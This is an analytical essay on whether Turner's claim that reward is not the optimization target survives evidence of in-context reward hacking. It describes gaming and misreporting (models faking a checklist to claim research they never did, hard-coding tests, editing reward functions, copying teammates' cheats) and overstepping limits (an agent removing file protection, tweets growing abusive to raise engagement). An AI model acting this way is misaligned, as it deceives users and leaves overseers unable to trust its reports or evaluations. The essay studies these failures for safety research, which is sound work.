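# In-context reward hacking and the claim that reward is not the optimization target

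## What Turner argued about reward and trained models

In-context reward hacking is a failure that occurs in AI models already in use. A model works toward a goal given in its prompt or through feedback, and it gets better at that goal while the side effects grow or the real quality of its work stalls. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt described the effect in 2024, in language models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) did not change. *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in 2022 by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, had argued that a model trained with reward does not necessarily end up pursuing reward, and had drawn practical advice from this. Whether the 2024 result damages Turner's argument depends on exactly what he claimed about how reward affects a model during training.

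### How reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that determines which action to take at each temperature. At first it is essentially random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds the learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

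With a language model, the prompt is usually the state and the whole answer is one action. The reward is typically a single number for that answer, often from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The policy starts as a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a huge body of text, rather than as a random one.

The algorithms that made this kind of training popular for language models are policy gradient methods. They share one basic update:

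$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with those weights takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this action more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ measures how well the action turned out, as either the reward itself or the reward minus some baseline, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

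Suppose a model writes four answers to the same prompt, and two earn a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0. One variant that Lambert describes subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. Each answer that earned 1 then scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each that earned 0 scores 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The weight update makes the answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

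Reward enters this update only as a multiplier. The policy doesn't need to take reward as an input, just as the thermostat's rule uses only the temperature. Once training stops, the reward is gone and the weights remain. The update is derived by finding the change to the weights that would most increase the expected total reward, so it's correct to say that the training procedure optimizes for reward. Turner wrote about a separate question, which is whether the trained network also pursues reward.

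### Two claims and a definition

Turner opens with a line from the standard textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. He thinks many people, including those who wrote the textbook, go from this definition to expecting that a very capable trained agent will want reward. He makes two claims against this expectation.

His first claim is a prediction about trained agents. They will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily.

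The second concerns what kind of thing a reward is. Turner argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", so it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a utility function, which in decision theory measures how good each outcome is compared with the others. Rewarding a robot for putting trash away strengthens the parts of its network that led it to recognize the trash, look for it and drop it in the can, but doesn't give the robot a measure of what a tidy room is worth. He concedes that practitioners sometimes treat reward as a tool for shaping the agent in this way, most obviously in reward shaping, where designers give extra reward along the way to steer the learning.

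To make the first claim precise, he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza. A reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza, while any other agent would still eat pizza that triggered no reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. A high score is not enough to meet it, because the two kinds of agent behave identically as long as pizza and reward always arrive together, and nobody could use their training records to distinguish them.

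### The case for the first claim

Turner's main argument is about which thoughts reward strengthens. For example, someone out with friends after work remembers that a pizza shop is nearby, takes out a wallet, lifts a slice and bites. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about friends, shops and pizza, and none of them had to be about reward. If the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, those thoughts would have been strengthened, and with enough repetition the diner would have moved toward caring about reward for its own sake. An agent can therefore become a reward optimizer, but Turner argues that the most direct path starts from an agent that already makes decisions with reward in mind.

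He then suggests replacing the pleasant-sounding word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and imagines a person who presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. The presses strengthen the robot's trash-handling routines. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button exists and what it does. Seizing the button would make it more inclined to press the button again, but Turner sees no reason it would want to, since nothing in its training has strengthened a concern for button presses. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, to keep anyone from changing its values. This would be dangerous too, but the robot's motive would be power and self-preservation rather than reward.

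One can object that the robot might have thought about reward from the start ("putting trash away will lead to reward, so grab the trash"). Turner replies that if the robot works in a blue room, one could just as well suppose that it grabs the trash because this will lead to the wall being blue. He sees no reason to single out either hypothesis in advance. This is a fair reply for a robot that starts from nothing, but a weaker one for a system that already has a concept of reward when training begins.

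This account also goes beyond the mathematics, because the update formula raises the probability of actions and has no term for thoughts. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he corrected this as untrue in general for policy gradient methods. In the revised text, he writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The claim about thoughts therefore rests on a hypothesis that neural networks change most easily along lines of reasoning they already have. This is plausible, but the formula alone does not establish it, and Turner says he isn't certain his model is right.

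Another objection is that training keeps whatever scores well, so it should favor agents that try to score well. Turner first replies that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly don't try to maximize it. More concretely, he imagines training in which the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which happens to be the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that cares about reward has no advantage over one that cares about the goal.

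This argument depends on the "if and only if" condition. If scoring errors reward some behavior that doesn't accomplish the task, and that behavior occurs during training, then an agent that tracks the score will outscore one that tracks the task. Turner presents the exact match between reward and task success as a simplification, but it is a large one, since real graders often make mistakes.

Turner also answers a more technical objection, based on convergence theorems. These state conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm is certain to arrive at the policy that collects the most reward, so if seizing the button yields the most reward, they seem to imply that the agent will learn to seize it. Turner illustrates with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbors. If taking drugs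 on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, the algorithm passes that value back until the agent sets off across the world for cocaine. Turner argues that the theorems fail to apply to real agents "even in spirit", because real agents don't try everything. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, and for similar reasons, he argues, real agents won't explore taking over their own reward.

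Theoretical work on policy gradients supports him about the importance of exploration. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied the simplest setting, with a separate parameter for every pair of state and action and with exact gradients. For a basic method, their bound on the number of steps needed to get close to the best policy grows with the square of this ratio:

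$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

The numerator is roughly the share of its time that the best policy spends in state $s$, and the denominator is the probability that training starts there. If the best policy spends a tenth of its time at the reward button and training starts there one time in a million, the ratio is 100,000 and its square is ten billion. If training never starts there, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. They also proved that first-order methods cannot avoid this dependence on coverage. *PC-PG* (2020), a paper about exploration in policy gradient methods, adds that when coverage is poor and rewards are rare, the gradient often vanishes.

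Agarwal and colleagues did obtain a bound without this ratio for the natural policy gradient, a more refined method. But that bound also assumes exact gradients, which a training run that works from samples does not have. When the method has to approximate, their results include coverage terms again.

All this means that training won't necessarily produce an agent that seeks to press the button, but it still could. If an agent presses the button by accident, the reward makes it more likely to do so again, as with any other rewarded action. Turner accepts this and proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do. He expects that by then, a robot that cares about trash will foresee that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer puts trash away, and will refuse. This argument requires the robot to care about trash before it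 learns about reward.

### The limits Turner set

The essay is more hedged than its title. Turner allows that reward can be an agent's target, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have some secondary, weaker values around reward, as he thinks people do. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by construction, would seize its reward signal, but he considers this irrelevant to the systems people train. In a review posted under the essay, Olli Järviniemi wrote that its lasting value was in showing that trained agents do not, by definition, optimize reward, so anyone who believes they do has to argue for it. Järviniemi later added that reward-seeking behavior is entirely compatible with that point, and very likely.

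In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods adjust a policy directly from experience, while model-based methods plan ahead using a learned or given model of how the world responds. The essay still covers language models, because Lambert lists PPO and REINFORCE among the main algorithms for training them.

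A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that this does not protect the claim. In its example, pulling the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right gives 0. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left. If training stops and the levers are swapped, it keeps pulling left forever. A second network is trained by the same algorithm, but it has a memory and receives the history of its rewards. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches, even though its weights are frozen throughout. A model-free algorithm has in effect produced a network that runs its own model-based learning inside, and that inner process does follow the reward.

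Turner's argument seems right to me as far as it goes, and it shows that the type of training algorithm does not determine what the trained network does.

The lever example is also limited because collecting the payoff is the task, so the example does not include the choice in Turner's definition between reward without pizza and pizza without reward.

The essay's other limit, which Turner acknowledges, is that he had not yet tried to analyze how starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations. This matters because the reply about the blue wall, and the expectation that care for the task comes before any thought of reward, both fit a robot that starts with no training. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its first reinforcement learning update, so thoughts about reward may be there from the start for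 training to strengthen, as Turner conceded in 2025.

### The advice

Turner concluded that people working on AI safety should distrust reasoning that assumes agents optimize reward. He thought they should instead see a trained agent as carrying out behaviors that past reward has strengthened. He also thought they should "stop worrying about finding 'outer objectives' which are safe to maximize". An outer objective is the goal that designers explicitly specify, here as a reward function. Turner did not expect training to produce an agent that maximizes this function, so he saw little point in asking what would happen if one did. He wanted them to focus on growing good cognition inside the agent.

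The advice covers more cases than the argument behind it. The argument concerns one way an objective could come to govern a model's behavior, in which reward changes the weights so that the model then pursues reward. A model can also act on a goal written into its prompt, which requires no change to the weights.

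## How a model with fixed weights comes to game its objective

A language model agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Its prompt contains the user's goal and some record of what has happened so far, so the model can compare its attempts and improve on them within a single run. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied the side effects of this improvement.

### The tweet loop

In one example, GPT-4 writes tweets to try to raise engagement, such as likes and replies. The model posts a tweet and sees how much engagement it gets from simulated users. In the next round, it rereads its earlier tweets and writes a new one meant to do better. This tweet is added to the record, and the cycle repeats.

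Suppose the first tweet is a mild complaint about late trains, and a harsher second one draws more replies. This is evidence that harsher tweets get more replies, so the model bases its third tweet on the second. Nobody asked for abuse, but the goal in the prompt didn't rule it out. In the experiment, the tweets' toxicity rose along with engagement.

Unlike reward in training, engagement here affects the next tweet only because the model reads it in the prompt. The optimization requires both the model to propose changes and the loop to show which ones worked.

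Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, put the general pattern into symbols. Let $u$ be the user's instruction and $\tau_t$ the record of everything the agent has done and observed up to step $t$. A person could score this record for helpfulness, $R_h$, and for safety, $R_s$. In-context reward hacking occurs when

$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad \text{but} \quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1)$$

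The agent is now more helpful and less safe than it was at the first step. The definition doesn't mention the model's weights or goals.

This can happen in two ways. The tweets are a case of output refinement, in which the agent keeps doing the same kind of thing but adjusts the content. In policy refinement, the agent changes its strategy. For example, when a GPT-3.5 agent in the 2024 work couldn't delete files because they were protected, it tried to remove the protection so that it could finish the job.

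Obstacles seem to drive the second route. Wan and colleagues ran agents on simulated tool tasks and varied how many tool errors could occur in a run. With GPT-3.5, the rate of unsafe behavior was 10% with no errors and 32% with up to two, but only 8% with up to three. They suspect that agents that meet too many errors give up before doing harm. GPT-4 showed no peak and tended to stop early when it couldn't finish safely. The percentages imply only about 50 runs per setting, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

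The loop can also run through a shared record rather than the model's own. In another version of the tweet task, several competing agents all saw the most engaging tweet of each round, and toxicity still rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs.

### Adding what the user left out

If the damage comes from what the user left out of the goal, adding it should help. LCO (LLM-based constraint optimization) does this without retraining the model. Before the agent starts, a model lists three to five safety rules for the task, such as "do not delete protected files", and adds them to the goal. The agent then generates several candidate actions, combines the best ones and rewrites the worst. GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks the rules, the agent stops.

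On the tweet task with GPT-4, toxicity rose in 76% of runs without LCO and in 37% with it. With no trend, we would expect a rise in about half of the runs. On the tool tasks, GPT-4's rate of unsafe behavior fell from 22.22% to 6.99%, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.69% for what appears to be the same setup.

On the tweet task, the written rules alone lowered GPT-4's figure to 42%, while the search over candidates alone lowered it only to 61%. This supports the idea that the incomplete goal is a large part of the problem. With GPT-3.5, however, engagement did not rise steadily under the rules alone, so some of the safety may have come from weaker optimization.

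LCO also needs more model calls, about 24 per task with three candidates instead of about five. A simpler prompt telling the model to put safety ahead of the task did better than LCO on tweets for two of the four models tested.

### When the feedback is wrong

In the tweet loop, harm can occur even when the engagement score is perfectly accurate, because the score doesn't measure that harm. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the score itself becomes inaccurate. One model played two roles, an author that edited an essay and a judge that gave advice and a score from 1 to 10. The researchers started with 23 college application essays and ran five rounds of editing, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 23 human annotators scored the essays against the same rubric. Three annotators scored each version, and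 none saw two versions from the same editing run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The humans saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. They thought the essays' depth, detail and style either stopped improving after one round or got worse.

The author and judge were each shown either one or three earlier rounds. When both were shown the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was statistically insignificant. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model, given the same history, make the same mistakes in applying the rubric, so the author makes the essay worse and the judge scores it as an improvement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*,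 describe something similar in training, where a model and its evaluator adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots, whereas in the essay experiment only the text in the prompts changed.

A third judge, used as a control, complicates this explanation. It was the same model but saw only one essay at a time, and its scores were close to the human ones. The shared error can't come from the weights alone, so the history must contribute to it. It isn't clear why equal histories matter so much, and with only 23 essays per setting, a statistically insignificant gap could still be real. Even so, the optimizing in this experiment looks like a shared error of judgment. The author was following the judge's advice, and neither had to look for a loophole.

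Bad feedback can also come from outside the model. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems by swapping the answers to two tests for each problem. If a program should double its input, the correct tests might be 2 → 4 and 5 → 10, and the altered ones 2 → 10 and 5 → 4. A model writes a program, sees one test that it fails, and revises, for up to eight turns. Separate hidden tests, all correct, measure whether the program works.

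All six models tested got worse over the turns, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 tended to break a correct program when given a false test and to undo the change when given a true one. Claude's errors more often built on one another and affected 57 problems, compared with 30 for GPT-5.

The most common failure, making up 40–70% of the errors for most models, was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the model decided it had misunderstood the problem and wrote a program for a different one. It's debatable whether this counts as hacking, since a human programmer who trusted the tests might also reconsider. The loop gave the model misleading feedback, and the model's own mistake was to give up a correct reading of the instructions because of one bad test. Hard coding, in which a program returns the expected answer for a particular test, is closer to deliberate gaming,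 but it was rarer for most models.

### When the model looks for a loophole

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found a clearer case of a model searching for ways to score well. After each attempt at a task, they told the model its score, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same conversation. In one task, the model could score well only by editing a checklist file to make the user think it had done research that it hadn't. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well through a solution the designers did not intend.

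GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts. With reflection, it did so in 2% of 512 rollouts, where a rollout is a series of attempts and reflections. Other models of the time reached rates as high as 97%. The single-attempt and rollout rates aren't directly comparable because a rollout gives the model several chances, but GPT-4o-mini still had about ten successes with reflection and none without it.

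The low score matters because it shows the model that its honest answer failed. In one transcript, the model first reports truthfully that the checklist is incomplete. After one reflection, it plans to claim that the checklist is complete, and it does so on the next attempt. This model had already been fine-tuned (trained further) on two milder forms of gaming. In these experiments the model itself does the optimizing, because it reads the score, reasons about how to raise it and acts on its plan.

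The task makes this behavior look more common than it would be in ordinary use, because in the prompt's scenario it's too late to finish the research and no honest answer can score well. The model could only game the task or fail honestly, whereas Turner's definition of a reward optimizer concerns an agent that could still do the task. Only models that had first been fine-tuned went as far as reward tampering, an extreme form of specification gaming in which the model edits the code that computes its own reward.

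### What training adds

McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts at a series of increasingly serious tasks. Here the score was a reward in the training sense, because it determined which attempts changed the weights. After training on attempts from the reflection rollouts, the model in two of three runs edited its reward function in rare cases when given a single attempt and no chance to reflect.

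Reward tampering never appeared in the three runs trained on data from single attempts, but two of them ended early because they stopped producing enough high-scoring examples to train on. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that reflection finds gaming strategies than that training on those strategies is especially likely to lead to tampering.

Training can also make a model more vulnerable when nobody intends to reward gaming. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write programs and revise them after seeing test results. On the problems with swapped answers, its counted hacks then rose from 229 to 855, and hard coding alone rose from 73 to 435. Its success rate on the unaltered problems rose only from 47.4% to 56.9%, far too little to explain the increase in hacks as the result of having more correct programs to spoil. It seems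 more likely that the model had learned to rely too heavily on test results.

Adding misleading test results to the training data cut the count to 85, well below its starting level. This version of the model improved by 2.8 percentage points over eight turns on the altered problems, while the version trained without such data lost 5.6 points. GPT-5 counted the hacks and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples they checked by hand. The model trained on misleading results did slightly worse on a separate set of new problems, apparently because it had also become too cautious about accurate feedback. A second model, R1-Distill 8B, followed the same pattern less strongly, going from 61 hacks to 196 and then to 119. A model's weights are fixed while it is spoiling a program, but how easily it does so depends partly on what its training rewarded.

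### Cheating that passes between agents

A model can also pick up a loophole that another model has found. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents until they learned to cheat automated tests, then had them work with agents without this training. The other agents picked up the cheating through shared code, shared memory and written plans. In some groups, the cheating continued after the original cheater left. Some models mostly ignored the cheating at first, but copied it after their own programs failed and they saw the errors.

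*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread without any such training. Every agent was a released model with fixed weights, GPT-5.6 Luna in most experiments. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a wrong test, which no correct program could pass, and their instructions prohibited cheating on the tests. They could also read a file of their teammates' programs, labeled to show whether the system had accepted or rejected each one. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the file held only honest work and 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat in it.

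The label may act as permission to cheat. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when researchers added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, agents worked alone with no example to copy, but were told that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams, saw an empty file and were not told this.

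But the example also gives agents a working method, and permission can't explain all of the copying. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Both explanations are probably partly right. With a shared file, each agent has less searching to do than the models in the reflection experiments, because one agent's discovery is enough for the whole team.

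Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. Among the fresh agents, 39% cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the work had labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but they worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test in small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled as accepted.

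### Whether stronger models do it more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game their objectives more. In the tests by Wan and colleagues without any safeguards, toxicity rose in 76% of GPT-4's runs and 55% of GPT-3.5's. On the tool tasks, however, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 32%. GPT-4 also did better in the essay experiment, where its judge gave inflated scores but human annotators thought its later drafts improved. In the checklist task, by contrast, stronger models found the deception more often and after fewer reflections.

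These results may differ because the failures depend on different skills. An essay loop goes wrong when the judge can't recognize good writing, so a better judge should help. Faking a checklist takes a plan, which a weak model may never think of. A stronger model may also be better at raising engagement, which would increase the side effects too. It may also be better at noticing that it can't finish a tool task safely. This explanation was formed after seeing the results, and most of the comparisons involve only two to four models.

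More recent results suggest that capability alone is a poor guide to whether a model will copy a cheat. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 often did. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had understood the problem. The two studies used different cheats and different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why some models resist.

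## What the objection shows, and the replies to it

Turner's critics don't appear to have used the 2024 results against him in print. The closest thing is that people often ask Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, whether reward is the optimization target after all, since language models seem to reward hack a lot. The objection below is a reconstruction of how someone could use in-context reward hacking to argue that it is.

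1. Language models in use optimize scores. When they get feedback on their attempts, their later attempts score higher.
2. They do this at the expense of what people want, as when the tweets became more abusive.
3. A system that raises a score at the expense of what people want has that score as its target.
4. So reward is the target of these models, and Turner gave false comfort when he told safety researchers to stop worrying about objectives that are safe to maximize.

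There is good evidence that models can optimize a score without changing their weights. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025), GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After each attempt, another copy of the model scored the steps from 0 to 3, and the attempt went back into the prompt with each score labeled "Reward". The model solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts. Independent attempts solved only 49%, even when a checker that knew the right answers picked the best one. Performance dropped when the researchers set every score to zero, so the model was using the scores. But most of the prompts also told it to build on its highest-scoring answers, to try something different, or to choose between the two, so the result shows that models can follow a score when asked to.

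It also shows that the optimization isn't always harmful, since the model actually solved more problems. The claim about harm holds for some tasks and scores.

The weaker step is inferring a target from a rising score, because the model may not be doing the optimizing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization through weights, through prompts and through selection, in which a program samples many answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its answers, and cheating always gets the top score while honest answers never do. If the program samples 100 answers, it will return a cheating one 63% of the time, although the model's own rate of cheating is still 1%. In the tweet loop, by contrast, the model reads the engagement figures and revises its tweets to raise them, so it's natural to call engagement its target.

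### Training reward and in-context objectives

Even then, the conclusion follows only if engagement is a reward in Turner's sense. The reward he wrote about changes a model's weights. A deployed model's action instead comes from

$$A_t \sim \pi_{\theta_*}(\,\cdot \mid S_t, C_t)$$

where $\theta_*$ stands for the weights at the end of training, $S_t$ for the current task and $C_t$ for the context, which includes earlier attempts and their scores. A tweet that gets 900 likes adds a line to $C_t$ and leaves $\theta_*$ as it was. If the user deletes the conversation, the effect of those likes on the model disappears. A training reward affects every later conversation, including those with people who have never heard of it.

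A model that pursues engagement is therefore not valuing its reward signal. Any rewards that shaped it came earlier and from elsewhere, and it receives none while it tweets. It tries to raise engagement because it was prompted to. Turner's pizza test, which checks whether an agent would take the reward and skip the task, doesn't fit this case because raising engagement is the task.

In their work on false programming tests, Chen and colleagues describe in-context reward hacking as a departure from "the desired behaviors learned during RL". Their results don't entirely fit this description, because reinforcement learning made one of their models hack more. If the description were right, it would count against the objection, since a model that departs from what its training rewarded is unlikely to be pursuing reward. Even where training does increase hacking, past reward can make a model more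 likely to pursue a score in its prompt without making it want reward.

The two kinds of score can also merge. If a company records engagement and trains the next version of the model on it, the in-context objective becomes a training reward. Readers raised this in the comments on Turner's reply, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. One said that a deployed model presumably has no reward signal to overwrite. Another expected the first human-level AIs to have one because they would keep learning while in use, and the first commenter agreed that this was likely. The distinction is clear in the 2024 experiments, where the weights never changed, but may not be in future products.

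### Turner's 2025 reply

Turner answered the question about reward hacking by dividing the term into reward optimization and specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. Hard coding the answers to tests is an example of specification gaming. Turner thinks the observed cases are "basically pure specification gaming", while his essay was about reward optimization.

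The 2022 essay supports Turner on this point, because it is about whether the robot would seize the button, not whether it would hide the trash under a rug. His position could otherwise look like a convenient redefinition, particularly as he admits that he had drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions were wrong.

The boundary is less clear in practice. One LessWrong commenter recalled an AI that was supposed to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter thought this looked more like hacking the score than gaming a specification. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, provides input to the reward function, so the AI had changed that input and not the reward function itself. That seems a reasonable way to classify the case, though the distinction makes no difference to someone who wanted a fast program.

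Several commenters doubted that the distinction matters much. One called specification gaming "weak" reward optimization and thought it basically equivalent to the "true" kind, except when an AI gets a chance to overwrite the reward value itself. Another commenter replied that developers who were confident a model was a true reward optimizer would have more reason to protect the reward function and less reason to worry that the model had learned some other goal. Weak reward optimization can still harm users, for example when it leads an agent to post abuse.

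Turner also says that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took an action. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, or seeking reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. This is a fair caution to his critics, but it also limits his own claim. If different motives can produce the same behavior, then "pure specification gaming" describes the models' behavior without establishing their motive.

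Turner's main concession is that he no longer endorses one of his 2022 arguments, which said that reward could become a system's primary goal only if the system began seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He dropped the argument because language models learn about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He also worries that models have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and might act it out once they regard themselves as smart AIs. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

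He gives another reason, which applies directly to models in use. He writes that it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward because "you could just tell it to". On this view, in-context reward hacking is unsurprising, since a model that follows instructions will pursue a number if the instructions name one. The 2022 argument therefore offers little comfort to a user who tells a model to pursue the wrong number.

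### Objectives that people write for deployed models

The objection is stronger against Turner's advice. Turner dismissed the search for safe outer objectives because he didn't expect training to produce an agent that maximizes one, and that reason doesn't apply to prompts. Companies train language models to follow prompts, so a model told to raise engagement will try to raise it. When the LCO researchers added the missing safety rules to the goal, far fewer runs became more toxic, so the wording of the objective mattered.

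Wahi reports that revising the prompt of a system in commercial use raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task. Unlike a bad tweet in one conversation, a prompt like this affects every later input until someone notices. It is easier to inspect than a change to the weights because anyone can read it, but reading a prompt doesn't always reveal how a model will respond.

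Turner's defenders can reply that his advice about outer objectives concerned reward functions used in training, not prompts, and this is the right reading of the essay. His alternative, growing good cognition inside the agent, also helps with bad objectives. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test that led other models to cheat, so the damage from a flawed objective depends partly on the model.

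The reply clears the essay of contradiction, but it also means that the objectives of deployed models still need attention. Neglecting them because of Turner's advice would be a mistake, though he didn't recommend that in the essay.

Still, a prompt's objective only has to be safe under the amount of optimization that the model and its feedback loop will actually apply, not under unlimited maximization. Wahi points out that a score can be wrong without doing harm. If it overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks the answers correctly. A score that is wrong only about very rare answers may be safe when a program picks from ten samples but dangerous when it picks from ten thousand.

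For this kind of selection, there is a limit on how far the returned answers can move from the model's usual ones. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

when the program picks the best of $n$ samples. The limit is about 1.4 for ten samples and 3.6 for a hundred. A limit on the length of a prompt gives no comparable guarantee, because one added line can change a model's behavior a great deal. Loops that rewrite their own instructions therefore need more careful objectives than a program that chooses among a few answers.

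### Gwern's argument from meta-learning

The writer Gwern poses a stronger challenge to Turner with the example of the swapped levers, posted in the LessWrong thread. The example is a case of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related problems until it can learn new ones by itself. Gwern compares policy gradient training to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who can.

The lever example becomes more realistic if the rewards are uncertain, which makes it a two-armed bandit. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, a network has been pulling the good one, and the odds that the arms have just swapped are 1 to 99. A failure has a probability of 0.8 if they have swapped and 0.2 if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4.

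| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% |

The network should stay with its current arm until the fourth failure, when a swap becomes more likely than not. Staying would then win 37% of the time and changing arms would win 63%, so the network changes, with its weights frozen throughout. A win would have divided the odds of a swap by 4, canceling one failure. The table assumes that any swap happened before the first failure, but the network should still change after four failures if there is a 1% chance of a swap before every pull.

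Nobody programs this calculation into the network. During training, switching arms after a run of failures tends to earn more reward, so the updates make switching more likely. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that the result approximates the best possible policy if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best weights, which real training may not do. The network could also just count failures and wins. Gwern accepts that a rule like this, which needs little computation, could replace the full calculation. Turner defined a reward optimizer by its choices, so a network that uses a counting rule could still be called one.

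The rewarded arm has to change during training. If the left arm always gave reward, a network that always pulled left would earn as much as one that tracked which arm gave reward, and training would not favor the second. This is Turner's argument about the red object, in which selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. When the rewarded arm keeps changing, a network can do consistently well only by tracking reward. Turner saw part of this in 2022, when he noted that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, while each task's own skills were strengthened only in that task. He replied that such training would select equally hard for agents that do the rewarded activities, though in this bandit the rewarded activity is tracking which arm gives reward.

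### What the bandit experiments found

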